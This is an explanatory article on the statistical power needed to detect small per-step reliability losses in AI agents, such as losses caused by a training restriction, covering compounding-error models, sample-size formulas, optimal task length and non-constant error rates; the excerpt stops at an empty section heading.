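# Statistical power for detecting small per-step reliability losses in AI agents

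## What is per-step reliability, and why do small losses matter?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command on a computer, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes or gives up. Long tasks need many actions, and one bad mistake can spoil the result, so success on them depends heavily on how often the agent errs at a single action. An increase in that error rate too small to notice on short tasks can make the agent fail a large share of long ones. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when the difference exists. It matters whenever a developer changes a model's training and wants to know whether the resulting agent has become slightly less reliable.

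An agent repairing a software bug might start with a copy of the program's code and a user's report that a function has begun to crash since an upgrade. It searches for the function, opens the file, writes a short script that triggers the crash, edits a few lines, reruns the script and submits the change. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on 441 real bugs of this kind, using a simple program that connects a model to a command line. In each round, called a *step*, the model reasons about what to do, issues one or more commands and gets their output back. The full record of one attempt is a *trajectory*. Across 8,649 attempts, the average trajectory had 36.6 steps and the median had 32. A test suite then checked whether each attempt had fixed the bug.

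*Per-step reliability*, written p, is the probability that the agent completes a step without an error that ruins the task. The *per-step error rate*, h, is 1 minus p. Most errors are harmless, such as when the agent mistypes a command, sees an error message and retypes it. An error is ruinous when, for example, the agent edits the wrong function, checks the edit with a faulty script and submits it.

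The tests in such an experiment give only a pass or a fail at the end, so p can only be estimated roughly from the success rate. Bruno and colleagues' agents succeeded in about 65% of attempts, and 65% success over 36.6 steps corresponds to a per-step reliability of about 98.8%. That figure combines three models and bugs of very different difficulty, and 820 of the 3,068 failures came from agents that reached a 75-step limit, which may have had no single step that caused the failure. Still, it suggests that reliabilities of 98% or 99% are realistic.

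### From single steps to whole tasks

To finish a task of n steps, the agent has to get through every one of them. It gets through the first with probability p, through the first two with probability p × p, and through all n with probability

success = p^n

The *50% horizon* is the task length, in steps, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(0.5), and so

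50% horizon = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

The derivation assumes that every step has the same chance of a ruinous error, independent of what happened at earlier steps. It also assumes that the agent cannot recover from a ruinous error, so a single one fails the task.

The formulas give the following results for four agents. The error ratio is each agent's per-step error rate divided by that of the agent with 99% per-step reliability.

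| Per-step reliability | Error ratio | 50% horizon (steps) | Success, 10 steps | Success, 37 steps | Success, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 69 | 90% | 69% | 22% |
| 98.9% | 1.1 | 63 | 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 98.5% | 1.5 | 46 | 86% | 57% | 10% |
| 98% | 2 | 34 | 82% | 47% | 5% |

An agent with 99% per-step reliability and one with 98% differ by one percentage point on a single step. Their success rates differ by 22 points on a bug of average length in the study by Bruno and colleagues, and at 150 steps the better agent finishes more than four times as many tasks. A drop from 99% to 98.9% is lost in rounding at 10 steps, but it shortens the horizon by six steps.

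The ratio between error rates explains the pattern better than the reliability percentages do. When the per-step error rate h is small, ln(p) is very nearly −h, so the 50% horizon is close to 0.69 divided by h. Doubling the error rate therefore roughly halves the horizon, whatever the agent's initial reliability. As agents improve, a smaller absolute drop in reliability is enough to halve the horizon. An agent that completes 1,000-step tasks half the time needs a per-step reliability of about 99.93%, and a drop to 99.86% would halve its horizon. Some agent runs are already this long. One of the longest trajectories in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test of coding agents that take instructions from a simulated user, had over 1,000 steps.

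*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states as a formal proposition that the horizon for any success rate s is ln(s) / ln(p). Its two simplifying assumptions resemble those of Yann LeCun, who used compounding errors to argue against language models in a 2023 talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues drew a hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics when they asked whether ever larger models are still worth the money as scores on short tasks improve by less and less. They showed that when per-step accuracy p is close to perfect, a small gain Δp lengthens the 50% horizon by about 0.69 × Δp / (1 − p)². A gain of a tenth of a percentage point therefore adds fewer than two steps for an agent at 98% and about seven for an agent at 99%.

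The horizon can therefore keep doubling while step accuracy barely changes. By the formula, an agent needs a step accuracy of 97.9% for a horizon of 32 steps, 98.9% for 64 and 99.5% for 128, so each doubling takes about half the improvement of the one before. Sinha and colleagues concluded that short-task benchmarks can give an illusion of slowing progress, since small gains in step accuracy compound into large gains in the length of task a model can complete. Small losses compound too, so an agent whose step accuracy drops from 99.5% to 99% loses half its horizon, while tests on short tasks show a drop of only half a percentage point.

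Toby Ord reached the same model from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he compared an agent to a radioactive atom, which has the same chance of decaying at every moment. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, or 22 steps for the agent with 99% per-step reliability.

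Ord measured task length by the time a human would need, as does *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by the research organisation METR, the source of the much-quoted "50% time horizon". Counting steps instead works well for comparing two closely related agents, but it can mislead when agents divide up their work differently. In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 171 coding tasks and the same connecting software. GPT-6.1 Sol took 32.9 steps on average and solved 58% of the tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 152.7 steps and solved 53%. Under the formula, these results imply a per-step reliability of about 98.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 99.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, even though GPT-6.1 Sol solved more tasks. DeepSeek's model does less in each step. Per-step reliabilities are comparable only between agents that do about the same amount of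 work per step.

Researchers disagree about how well real agents fit the two assumptions. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Ord dropped the assumption of a constant error rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Zhao replied in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that a curve of success against task length alone cannot show whether the error rate falls, holds steady or rises within a task. Sinha and colleagues found in experiments that many models err more often when their own earlier errors are in their context.

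The evidence on recovery is mixed too. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents rarely catch or reverse an early mistake on a long task, which is close to what the formula assumes. However, METR's paper attributes the growth of time horizons partly to agents adapting better to mistakes. Defining p by ruinous errors partly accounts for recovery, since a mistake that the agent repairs does not lower p. The formula is good enough as a baseline for planning a test.

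### Significance, power and the minimum detectable difference

An agent working at its 50% horizon is as likely to pass as a fair coin is to land heads, so coin flips are a simple way to introduce the statistics. In *Statistics Done Wrong*, Reinhart (2015) imagines a gambler whose coin may land heads 60% of the time. A suspicious opponent flips it 100 times. A fair coin gives between 40 and 60 heads in about 95% of such trials, so the opponent decides to call the coin unfair if the count falls outside that range.

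A tester who follows the rule will wrongly call a fair coin biased about 5% of the time. This false-alarm risk is the *significance level*, which the tester chooses before the first flip. A result outside the range is "statistically significant".

The power of the test is the probability that it detects a biased coin. Reinhart puts it at only 50% for 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. With 1,000 flips, the range for a fair coin narrows to between 469 and 531 heads, and the biased coin's count will almost certainly fall outside it. Researchers usually accept a power of 80%.

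The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that a given design detects with the stated power, here 80%. With 100 flips, the coin has to land heads roughly 65% of the time, a bias of about 15 percentage points, for the test to detect it in 80% of trials. With 1,000 flips, about 54.5% is enough, a bias of 4.5 points. A coin that lands heads 52% of the time would usually go undetected in both trials.

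*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies these definitions to tests of language models. In one worked example with invented but plausible inputs, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points requires 969 questions.

A test with too little power does harm when people treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of safety. Reinhart describes how American states came to allow right turns at red lights in the 1970s. A consultant in Virginia counted accidents at 20 intersections and found 308 before the change and 337 in a similar period after it. The consultant reported that the increase was not statistically significant. The head of the state's highway department then wrote to the governor that "we can discern no significant hazard". Further small studies also found no significant increase, and the practice spread across the country. Years later, larger datasets showed that collisions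 involving right turns had risen by about 20% and that drivers turning right were hitting 60% more pedestrians.

### Testing a training restriction

An *ablation* is an experiment that compares a system with and without one of its components. Bruno and colleagues ran one on the bug reports. They took 65 reports that contained every kind of information, deleted one kind at a time, and found that agents fixed significantly fewer bugs when the suggested fixes were missing.

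The component can also be a *training restriction*, a rule that limits how a developer may train a model, for safety or another purpose. For example, a developer might forbid its engineers from rewarding or penalising the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, in the hope that this text remains an accurate record that human reviewers can check. Such a rule prevents some ways of improving the model, so it may reduce capability. To measure any reduction, the developer trains one model under the rule and another without it, keeps everything else the same, and runs both as agents on the same tasks.

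It makes sense to test a rule on small models first, because full training runs are expensive. Few developers will pay for two, one with the rule and one without, just to measure how much a single rule hurts performance, especially when they have several rules to choose from. Comparing two small models on a modest set of tasks will quickly reveal a rule that does severe harm. But when the two scores are close, developers have to decide whether the rule does little harm or the experiment was too small to detect it.

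Suppose the unrestricted agent has a per-step reliability of 99% and the restricted one has 98%. The restriction halves the horizon, and the success rate on 37-step tasks drops from 69% to 47%. If the restricted agent's reliability is 98.9% instead, the horizon shrinks from 69 steps to 63, and the success rates on those tasks differ by less than three percentage points. How much testing does it take to tell two such agents apart?

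## How many trajectories does it take, and how long should they be?

On tasks of 50 steps, a tester needs about 64 trajectories per agent to distinguish 99% per-step reliability from 98%, and about 4,270 per agent to distinguish 99% from 98.9%. Both figures come from a textbook formula for comparing two pass rates, assuming the usual 80% power and 5% significance level.

### The formula for comparing two pass rates

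Suppose that each agent makes N attempts at tasks of the same length, and that their true success rates are S1 and S2. Score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. A single score has a variance of S(1 − S). The variance peaks at 0.25 when the agent passes half the time, and it shrinks towards zero as the agent comes to pass always or never. Averaging N independent scores divides the variance by N. If the two agents' results are independent of each other, the variance of the difference between their averages is the sum of the two variances. The square root of that sum is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one:

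standard error = √( [S1(1 − S1) + S2(1 − S2)] / N )

In a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, a difference counts as significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction.

Power adds a second requirement. Measured differences scatter around the true one in a bell curve, and 20% of them fall short of it by more than 0.84 standard errors. For the other 80% to count as significant, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting S1 − S2 equal to 2.80 standard errors, squaring both sides and solving for N gives

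N per agent = 7.85 × [S1(1 − S1) + S2(1 − S2)] / (S1 − S2)²

The constant is the square of 2.80 (more exactly, 2.8016). A methods paper, *The experimental design of postmortem studies*, gives larger values for stricter standards. The constant is 10.51 for 90% power, which requires a third more trajectories, and 11.68 for 80% power at a 1% significance level, which requires about 50% more.

Miller's more general formula also covers two models that answer the same questions and models that answer each question several times. The version above is the special case in which each agent attempts its own random selection of tasks once. It holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, because the variance of a set of ones and zeros depends only on its average. Per-step reliability enters the formula only through S = p^n, which assumes a constant error rate. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*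 (2026) reports that an agent's edits fail more often after a failed edit.

For the 50-step comparison, the success rates are 0.99^50 = 0.605 and 0.98^50 = 0.364. Their variances, 0.239 and 0.232, add up to 0.471. The difference between the rates is 0.241, and its square is 0.058. Multiplying 7.85 by 0.471 and dividing by 0.058 gives 64. The same calculation produces the rest of this table. The last column multiplies trajectories by task length, assuming every attempt runs to the end.

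| Reliabilities compared | Task length (steps) | Success rates | Trajectories per agent | Steps per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 98% | 10 | 90.4% and 81.7% | 243 | 2,430 |
| 99% and 98% | 50 | 60.5% and 36.4% | 64 | 3,200 |
| 99% and 98% | 100 | 36.6% and 13.3% | 50 | 5,000 |
| 99% and 98% | 200 | 13.4% and 1.8% | 77 | 15,400 |
| 99.9% and 99.8% | 500 | 60.6% and 36.8% | 65 | 32,500 |
| 99% and 98.9% | 10 | 90.4% and 89.5% | 17,100 | 171,000 |
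| 99% and 98.9% | 50 | 60.5% and 57.5% | 4,270 | 213,500 |
| 99% and 98.9% | 100 | 36.6% and 33.1% | 2,880 | 288,000 |
| 99% and 98.9% | 200 | 13.4% and 10.9% | 2,790 | 558,000 |

Textbooks differ slightly on the formula. *Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample-size calculation, computes the 1.96 term from the average of the two success rates, because the test starts by assuming the agents are equal. This adds about three trajectories to each of the first four rows, too few to affect any plan.

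### Why the error ratio matters more than the gap

Detecting a drop in per-step reliability from 99.9% to 99.8% takes 65 trajectories per agent, while detecting a drop from 99% to 98.9% takes 4,270, although both drops are a tenth of a percentage point. These figures assume tasks long enough that the better agent passes about 60% of the time. A drop from 99% to 98% is ten times as large in percentage points, but it takes almost the same number of trajectories to detect as the drop from 99.9% to 99.8% because both double the error rate.

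The success rate p^n is approximately e^(−hn), so it depends only on the product of the per-step error rate h and the task length n. An agent with a tenth of the error rate passes tasks ten times as long about as often. Once the tester has matched task length to the agents' reliability, the number of trajectories needed depends only on the ratio between the two agents' error rates.

Differences in pass rates can mislead in the same way. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends nine runs per agent, where a run is one pass through a whole benchmark, to detect an improvement of two percentage points, and 36 runs to detect one point. The fourfold rise follows from the squared difference in the formula. But two points can stand for very different changes in the agent. Since ln(S) equals n × ln(p), the task length cancels when both agents attempt tasks of the same length:

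error ratio = ln(S2) / ln(S1)

By this conversion, a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 88% means the per-step error rate has risen by 21%, while a fall from 50% to 48% means it has risen by only 6%.

Medical statisticians worked out how many observations it takes to detect a given ratio, because trials often compare how fast patients die or relapse under two treatments. The ratio between the two rates is the *hazard ratio*, and for agents it is the error ratio. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives the usual planning rule, Schoenfeld's formula, which sets the number of deaths or other events that a trial has to observe. With equal numbers of patients in the two groups, 80% power and a two-sided 5% level, it reduces to

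total errors needed = 31.4 / (ln ratio)²

where the total covers both agents. A short derivation shows where the 31.4 comes from. Let both agents take the same number of steps, and count their ruinous errors, E1 and E2. For rare, independent events, the variance of a count is about equal to its mean, and the variance of its logarithm is about 1 divided by the count. The logarithm of E2/E1 therefore has a variance of 1/E1 + 1/E2, which is close to 4/D when the two agents share D errors fairly evenly. For 80% power, the logarithm of the true ratio has to equal 2.80 standard errors, so its square has to equal 7.85 × 4 / D, and 7.85 × 4 is 31.4.

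| Error ratio | Total errors needed | Steps per agent, if the better one is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 650 |
| 2 | 65 | 2,200 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 7,600 |
| 1.25 | 631 | 28,000 |
| 1.1 | 3,460 | 165,000 |
| 1.05 | 13,200 | 643,000 |

The last column divides the total number of errors by the sum of the two error rates. For agents that are ten times as reliable, the second column stays the same and the last one grows tenfold, since errors occur a tenth as often. In the table, halving the excess error rate, for instance from 10% to 5%, means the tester needs about four times as many errors. In the trial that *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* uses as its example, the researchers assumed a hazard ratio of about 0.85 and needed 1,156 events.

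A pass/fail test counts failed trajectories rather than errors, so a trajectory with several errors counts only once. This makes little difference for tasks of moderate length. In the comparison of 99% with 98%, the trajectories in the first table produce about 68 failures in total on 10-step tasks, 66 on 50-step tasks and 75 on 100-step tasks, compared with the 65 errors that Schoenfeld's formula requires. On 200-step tasks the total rises to 143, because many failed trajectories contain more than one error.

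The tester divides the required number of errors by the average failure rate to get the number of trajectories. A study of deaths among Ethiopian patients on HIV treatment, *Association of antiretroviral regimen changes and tuberculosis preventive therapy with all-cause mortality*, uses the same calculation. In earlier data, mortality was 20.8% with the usual drugs and 9.7% with an added tuberculosis medicine. The ratio of the logarithms of the survival rates gives a hazard ratio of 2.28, and detecting a ratio that large requires 46 deaths. The average risk of death was 15.25%, so the researchers needed 46 / 0.1525, or about 302 patients. For the two agents on 50-step tasks, 65 errors divided by an average failure rate of 51.5% gives about 126 trajectories, or 63 per agent, one fewer than the two-proportion formula gives.

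Solved for the ratio, the rule gives the smallest loss that a finished experiment could have detected:

minimum detectable ratio = e^(5.6 / √D)

Here D is the two agents' total number of failures. Suppose two agents like those of Bruno and colleagues each attempted 441 bugs once, the better one fixed 65%, and the tester treated all the attempts as independent. The minimum detectable ratio would be about 1.35, which corresponds to a second agent that fixes 56%. With a ratio of 1.2, the second agent would fix about 60%, and the test would miss the difference about six times in ten.

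Many agent experiments are no larger than this. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which measured how often computer-using agents leak information, reports that its main comparison, with 117 trials per arm, can detect a difference of 11.7 percentage points, and that a second comparison, with 50 trials, can detect 17.2 points. These figures apply only to rates near 0% or 100%, where the variance is small. With pass rates near 50%, 117 trajectories per agent can detect a difference of about 18 points, or an error ratio of 1.7.

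Planners also get the arithmetic wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes an experiment on 144 tasks with three repetitions per condition. Adjusted for the similarity of repeated attempts at the same task, the data are equivalent to roughly 400 to 550 independent comparisons, enough to detect a difference of eight to ten points. The experimenters wanted to show that some differences were smaller than five points, which would take about 1,500 comparisons. An earlier draft of the plan gave the detectable difference as four to five points, but the published version withdraws that claim because it does not follow from the formula.

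### How much one trajectory reveals

In the first table, the number of trajectories for 99% against 98% falls from 243 to 50 as tasks grow from 10 to 100 steps, and then rises again. A quantity from statistical theory, *Fisher information*, explains the pattern. It measures how precisely one observation pins down an unknown number, here the error rate h. For a pass/fail result it is the squared slope of the success rate, as h changes, divided by the variance of the score:

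information = (dS/dh)² / [S(1 − S)]

A large slope helps because a small change in the error rate then changes the pass rate a lot, while a large variance hurts. N independent trajectories contain N times the information of one, and the best estimate of h from them has a variance of about 1 divided by that total information.

With S = e^(−hn), the slope is −n × e^(−hn). Squaring it and dividing by e^(−hn) × (1 − e^(−hn)) leaves

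information in one pass/fail trajectory = n² / (e^(hn) − 1)

The product hn is the average number of ruinous errors the agent would make over n steps if it carried on after each one. When hn is small, e^(hn) − 1 is close to hn and the information is close to n/h, so doubling the task length roughly doubles the information. When hn is large, the exponential in the denominator grows faster than n², so the information falls toward zero.

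On 10-step tasks, the agent with 99% per-step reliability passes about nine times in ten and the one with 98% about eight times in ten. Both usually pass, so most of the evidence that distinguishes them comes from the few trajectories that fail. On 500-step tasks, nearly every trajectory fails, with the better agent passing 0.7% of the time and the worse one 0.004%. If both carried on after their mistakes, the better agent would average five ruinous errors per trajectory and the worse one ten, but the test marks both trajectories as failures. The formula gives about 1,200 trajectories per agent at this length, enough for the better agent to pass about eight times. This figure is rough because the bell-curve approximation is poor with so few passes.

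To find the length that gives the most information per trajectory, write x for hn and set the derivative of x² / (e^x − 1) to zero. The condition simplifies to

x = 2 × (1 − e^(−x))

The only nonzero solution is x ≈ 1.59, so the best length is 1.59/h steps, about 2.3 times the 50% horizon. An agent succeeds on tasks of that length with probability e^(−1.59), or about 20%. For an error rate of 1.5%, halfway between the two agents' rates, the best length is 106 steps, which agrees with the low point near 100 steps in the first table.

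The same mathematics applies to pooled COVID-19 testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from several people and runs one test on the mixture. The test comes back positive if at least one of them has the virus, just as a trajectory fails if it contains at least one ruinous step. *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance* (Brault, Mallein and Rupprecht, 2021) shows that a survey of how common the virus is needs the fewest tests when about 80% of pools come back positive, a result that involves the same constant, 1.59.

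Moderate departures from the best task length also add few trajectories. Brault and colleagues describe the curve of tests against pool size as wide and flat at the bottom, and the curve for agents has the same shape. Between 60 and 150 steps, comparing 99% with 98% takes at most 58 trajectories per agent, against 50 at the best length. Outside that range, tasks that are too long increase the number of trajectories more than tasks that are too short. Tasks a tenth of the best length need about five times as many trajectories, while tasks five times the best length need about 24 times as many. A tester who is unsure how reliable the agents are should therefore lean towards shorter tasks.

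### Fewest trajectories or fewest steps?

A 100-step trajectory uses ten times as many steps as a 10-step one, and a tester who pays by the step may prefer many short tasks. Dividing the information in a trajectory by its length gives

information per step = n / (e^(hn) − 1)

Information per step is highest for the shortest tasks and falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, each step gives about 69% as much information as in a very short task. At the length that needs the fewest trajectories, it gives 41%. The decline happens because a ruinous error settles a trajectory's outcome, so every later step uses up the budget without adding information.

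When the total number of steps is fixed, longer tasks reduce power. With 5,000 steps per agent, a tester comparing per-step reliabilities of 99% and 98% has 98% power with 500 tasks of 10 steps, 94% with 100 tasks of 50 steps, 80% with 50 tasks of 100 steps, and 36% with 25 tasks of 200 steps.

Brault and colleagues found the same conflict between tests and people. They calculated what a survey would need to measure a prevalence of 3% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a perfect test:

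| People per pool | Tests | People sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,100 | 29,100 |
| 10 | 3,350 | 33,500 |
| 20 | 1,973 | 39,460 |
| 50 | 1,349 | 67,450 |
| 100 | 1,884 | 188,400 |
| 200 | 10,378 | 2,075,600 |

Pools of 50 need the fewest tests, but they require samples from more than twice as many people as individual testing. Pools of 20 avoid most of the tests and need only about a third more people. For agents, the equivalent compromise is a task somewhat shorter than the 50% horizon.

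The right compromise depends on how much each trajectory costs regardless of its length. *Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments* (Yeh, Wong and Zhou, 2025) models the cost of a pooled test as a fixed price for the laboratory assay plus a price for each person in the pool, then divides the information from each pool by its cost. An agent's trajectory fits the same model. The fixed cost may include starting a clean copy of a computer environment, installing software and running the final tests, and each step adds its own cost.

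If the set-up costs as much as *a* steps, the tester should maximise n² / (e^(hn) − 1) divided by (a + n). For agents with an average error rate of 1.5%, the results are:

| Set-up cost, in steps | Best task length (steps) | Success rate at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | as short as possible | near 100% |
| 10 | 31 | 63% |
| 30 | 47 | 50% |
| 100 | 68 | 36% |
| 300 | 86 | 28% |
| far more than all the steps together | 106 | 20% |

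Even a modest set-up cost makes very short tasks inefficient. If starting a trajectory costs as much as 30 steps, a test made of 10-step tasks costs about 80% more than one made of 47-step tasks for the same information. A test made of 106-step tasks, the best length when only the number of trajectories counts, costs about 30% more than the 47-step test. Both calculations leave out the work of writing the tasks, which is part of the set-up cost if each task is used for only one attempt.

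*Transect* (2026) points out that long agent evaluations are slow and expensive, so evaluators can run only a few repetitions and the results lack statistical power. Up to the best length, longer tasks partly make up for having fewer repetitions, because each repetition is more informative. Past that length, evaluators get fewer repetitions and also learn less from each.

### Matching the tasks to the agents

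Most testers take their tasks from existing benchmarks, whose lengths may not suit the agents. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives representative lengths of eight steps for GAIA (questions for general assistants), 15 for WebArena (tasks on websites), 20 for tau-bench (customer service), and 30 for both SWE-bench (software bugs) and OSWorld (computer use). If success followed the formula p^n, distinguishing a per-step reliability of 99% from 98% would take about 300 trajectories per agent at GAIA's length, 167 at WebArena's, 129 at tau-bench's, and 92 at the length of SWE-bench and OSWorld.

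All of these are shorter than the length that needs the fewest trajectories, and the gap grows as agents improve. Distinguishing agents with per-step reliabilities of 99.9% and 99.8% requires about 2,950 trajectories per agent with eight-step tasks and about 800 with 30-step tasks, compared with 65 with 500-step tasks. A developer who keeps the same benchmark and number of runs for several generations of models therefore becomes steadily less able to detect a doubling of the error rate.

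Mistakes in grading also change the best length. A test suite may pass a faulty repair or reject a sound one. Yeh and colleagues give the probability that an imperfect test marks a pool as positive, and in terms of agents their formula becomes

measured pass rate = (1 − a) + (a + b − 1) × S

where *a* is the share of spoiled attempts that the grader catches and *b* is the share of sound attempts that it accepts. The factor a + b − 1 shrinks every difference between agents. In the chlamydia screening programme that Yeh and colleagues use as their example, *a* is 93% and *b* is 96%, so the factor is 0.89.

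A grader with those error rates would raise the number of trajectories needed to distinguish 99% from 98% per-step reliability from 64 to about 81 on 50-step tasks. The increase is larger on much shorter or longer tasks. On 10-step tasks the number rises from 243 to 352, because most attempts pass and wrongly rejected repairs obscure the few real failures. On 200-step tasks it more than doubles, from 77 to 170, because nearly every attempt fails and the few faulty repairs that the grader accepts can outnumber the real successes. With this grader, the task length that requires the fewest trajectories falls from 100 steps to about 85, which gives the tester another reason to avoid tasks that the agents almost always fail.

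All these calculations need a rough value for the error rate before the experiment begins. Brault and colleagues suggest guessing the rate, choosing a pool size to suit, and using the test results to improve the estimate, optionally changing the pool size as the survey proceeds. An agent tester can do much the same with a pilot of a few dozen trajectories from the unrestricted model. If the model passes 90% of them, the tasks are too short to use trajectories well, and if it passes 5%, they are too long on every measure. A pass rate between about 35% and 65% suits most budgets. It leaves the second agent room to do worse without failing almost everything, and because the optimum is flat, an imprecise pilot does little harm.

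The pilot cannot determine whether agents make the same errors on short and long tasks. The efficiency of short tasks depends on the assumption that early steps in a trajectory are as likely to go wrong as late ones. If a training restriction weakens an agent only when its context is long, 500 tasks of 10 steps could show no difference, even though the calculated power is 98%.

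## What changes when errors are not independent?

Under the formula p^n, an agent has the same chance of a ruinous error at every step of every task. But real agents repair some of their mistakes, find some tasks harder than others of the same length, and may make errors more often as a trajectory grows longer. If the error rate rises, short tests can miss a loss in reliability entirely, while recovery and uneven difficulty mostly increase the number of trajectories a tester needs.

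### Error rates that rise within a trajectory

To find out why models fail at long but easy tasks, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a list. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time, but the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

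Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Context length alone might lower accuracy, or a model might make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. To separate the two causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the invented answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so context length caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but inserted errors still made them less accurate.

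"Thinking" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, largely avoided self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same result. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in its context. They also note that thinking models' context excludes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each turn less dependent on the ones before. If the training explains the result, restricting reinforcement learning could bring self-conditioning back, and the harm would appear only in trajectories that already contain mistakes.

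An error in a running total exists only in the conversation, but a coding agent's mistake also stays in the files it edited. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments with planted histories cannot separate the effect of an error in the conversation from that of an error in the environment, because they have no environment. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled it, though they acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

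Self-conditioning has a limited effect on a pass/fail test, because once an error has ruined the run, later errors do not change the result. It lowers the success rate only when harmless mistakes make a ruinous one more likely, or when it stops the agent from repairing a mistake. A long context can lower the success rate more, because it raises the chance of the first ruinous error.

The same distinction helps explain a puzzle in Shubhra Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which tested nine models, most of them from 2024, on four families of synthetic tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. Mittal grouped 10,664 trajectories into 36 cells, one for each combination of model and task family, and compared three shapes for the decline in success with task length. A geometric curve, p^n, fitted best in 28 cells. Yet average per-step accuracy fell from 58% in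 the first third of long trajectories to 44% in the last third, which seems to contradict a constant error rate.

The accuracy figures average over all steps, including those after the first error. A wrong balance can make every later answer wrong even if the agent makes no new mistake, so average accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first error never changed. The curve fitting is also weak evidence, because Mittal compared the geometric curve only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, and used only five task lengths, from two steps to 32.

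The results in some cells clearly do not fit p^n. In the one family where models had to call tools to follow a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B passed every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with 16. A constant error rate that gives 87% at eight links would give 76% at 16. Every score in that family is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts per length. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the 13% score runs from about 4% to 38%, which excludes 76%.

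The two studies got conflicting results from shortening the context. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they could see only the most recent turns. Mittal shortened the history in a similar way, but success fell faster as tasks got longer. A tester therefore cannot assume that trimming an agent's context will keep its error rate constant.

Survival analysis has a standard way to describe a changing error rate, the *Weibull curve*. If H is the 50% horizon and n the task length,

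success = 0.5^((n/H)^k)

When k is 1, this is p^n. When k is above 1, the error rate rises as the task goes on, and when k is below 1, it falls. An agent with a k of 2 passes 84% of tasks half as long as its horizon and 6% of tasks twice as long as its horizon. With a constant error rate, it would pass 71% and 25%. Short tests therefore make an agent with a k of 2 look better than it is on long tasks.

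A rising error rate does not by itself increase the number of trajectories a tester needs. If the restricted agent's error rate is always double the other agent's, the comparison still needs about 65 errors in total, because Schoenfeld's formula depends only on the ratio. The tester just has to choose task lengths based on their pass rates. But the sample size changes a great deal when the ratio changes during the task.

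### A loss that begins after step 100

Suppose that the unrestricted agent has a per-step reliability of 99.5% throughout. The restricted agent is identical for the first 100 steps, after which its reliability drops to 99%. The two-proportion formula gives these numbers for 80% power:

| Task length (steps) | Unrestricted agent passes | Restricted agent passes | Trajectories per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
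| 20 | 90.5% | 90.5% | no number is enough |
| 100 | 60.6% | 60.6% | no number is enough |
| 120 | 54.8% | 49.5% | 1,420 |
| 150 | 47.1% | 36.6% | 343 |
| 200 | 36.7% | 22.2% | 151 |
| 300 | 22.2% | 8.1% | 98 |

On 20-step tasks the true difference is zero, so more testing only makes the tester more confident in the wrong answer. If 10,000 tasks per agent produce equal pass rates, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 percentage points. A tester who trusted p^n would conclude that the restriction raises the error rate by at most 9% and that the restricted agent passes at least 33% of 200-step tasks, when it actually passes 22%.

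Those short tests use 200,000 steps per agent. The 151 trajectories of 200 steps use at most about 30,000 and have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If the error rate had doubled from the first step, 50 trajectories would be enough. Three times as many are needed because the agents are identical for the first 100 steps of each task. In tasks of 120 steps, the agents differ only in the last 20.

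### Recovery from errors

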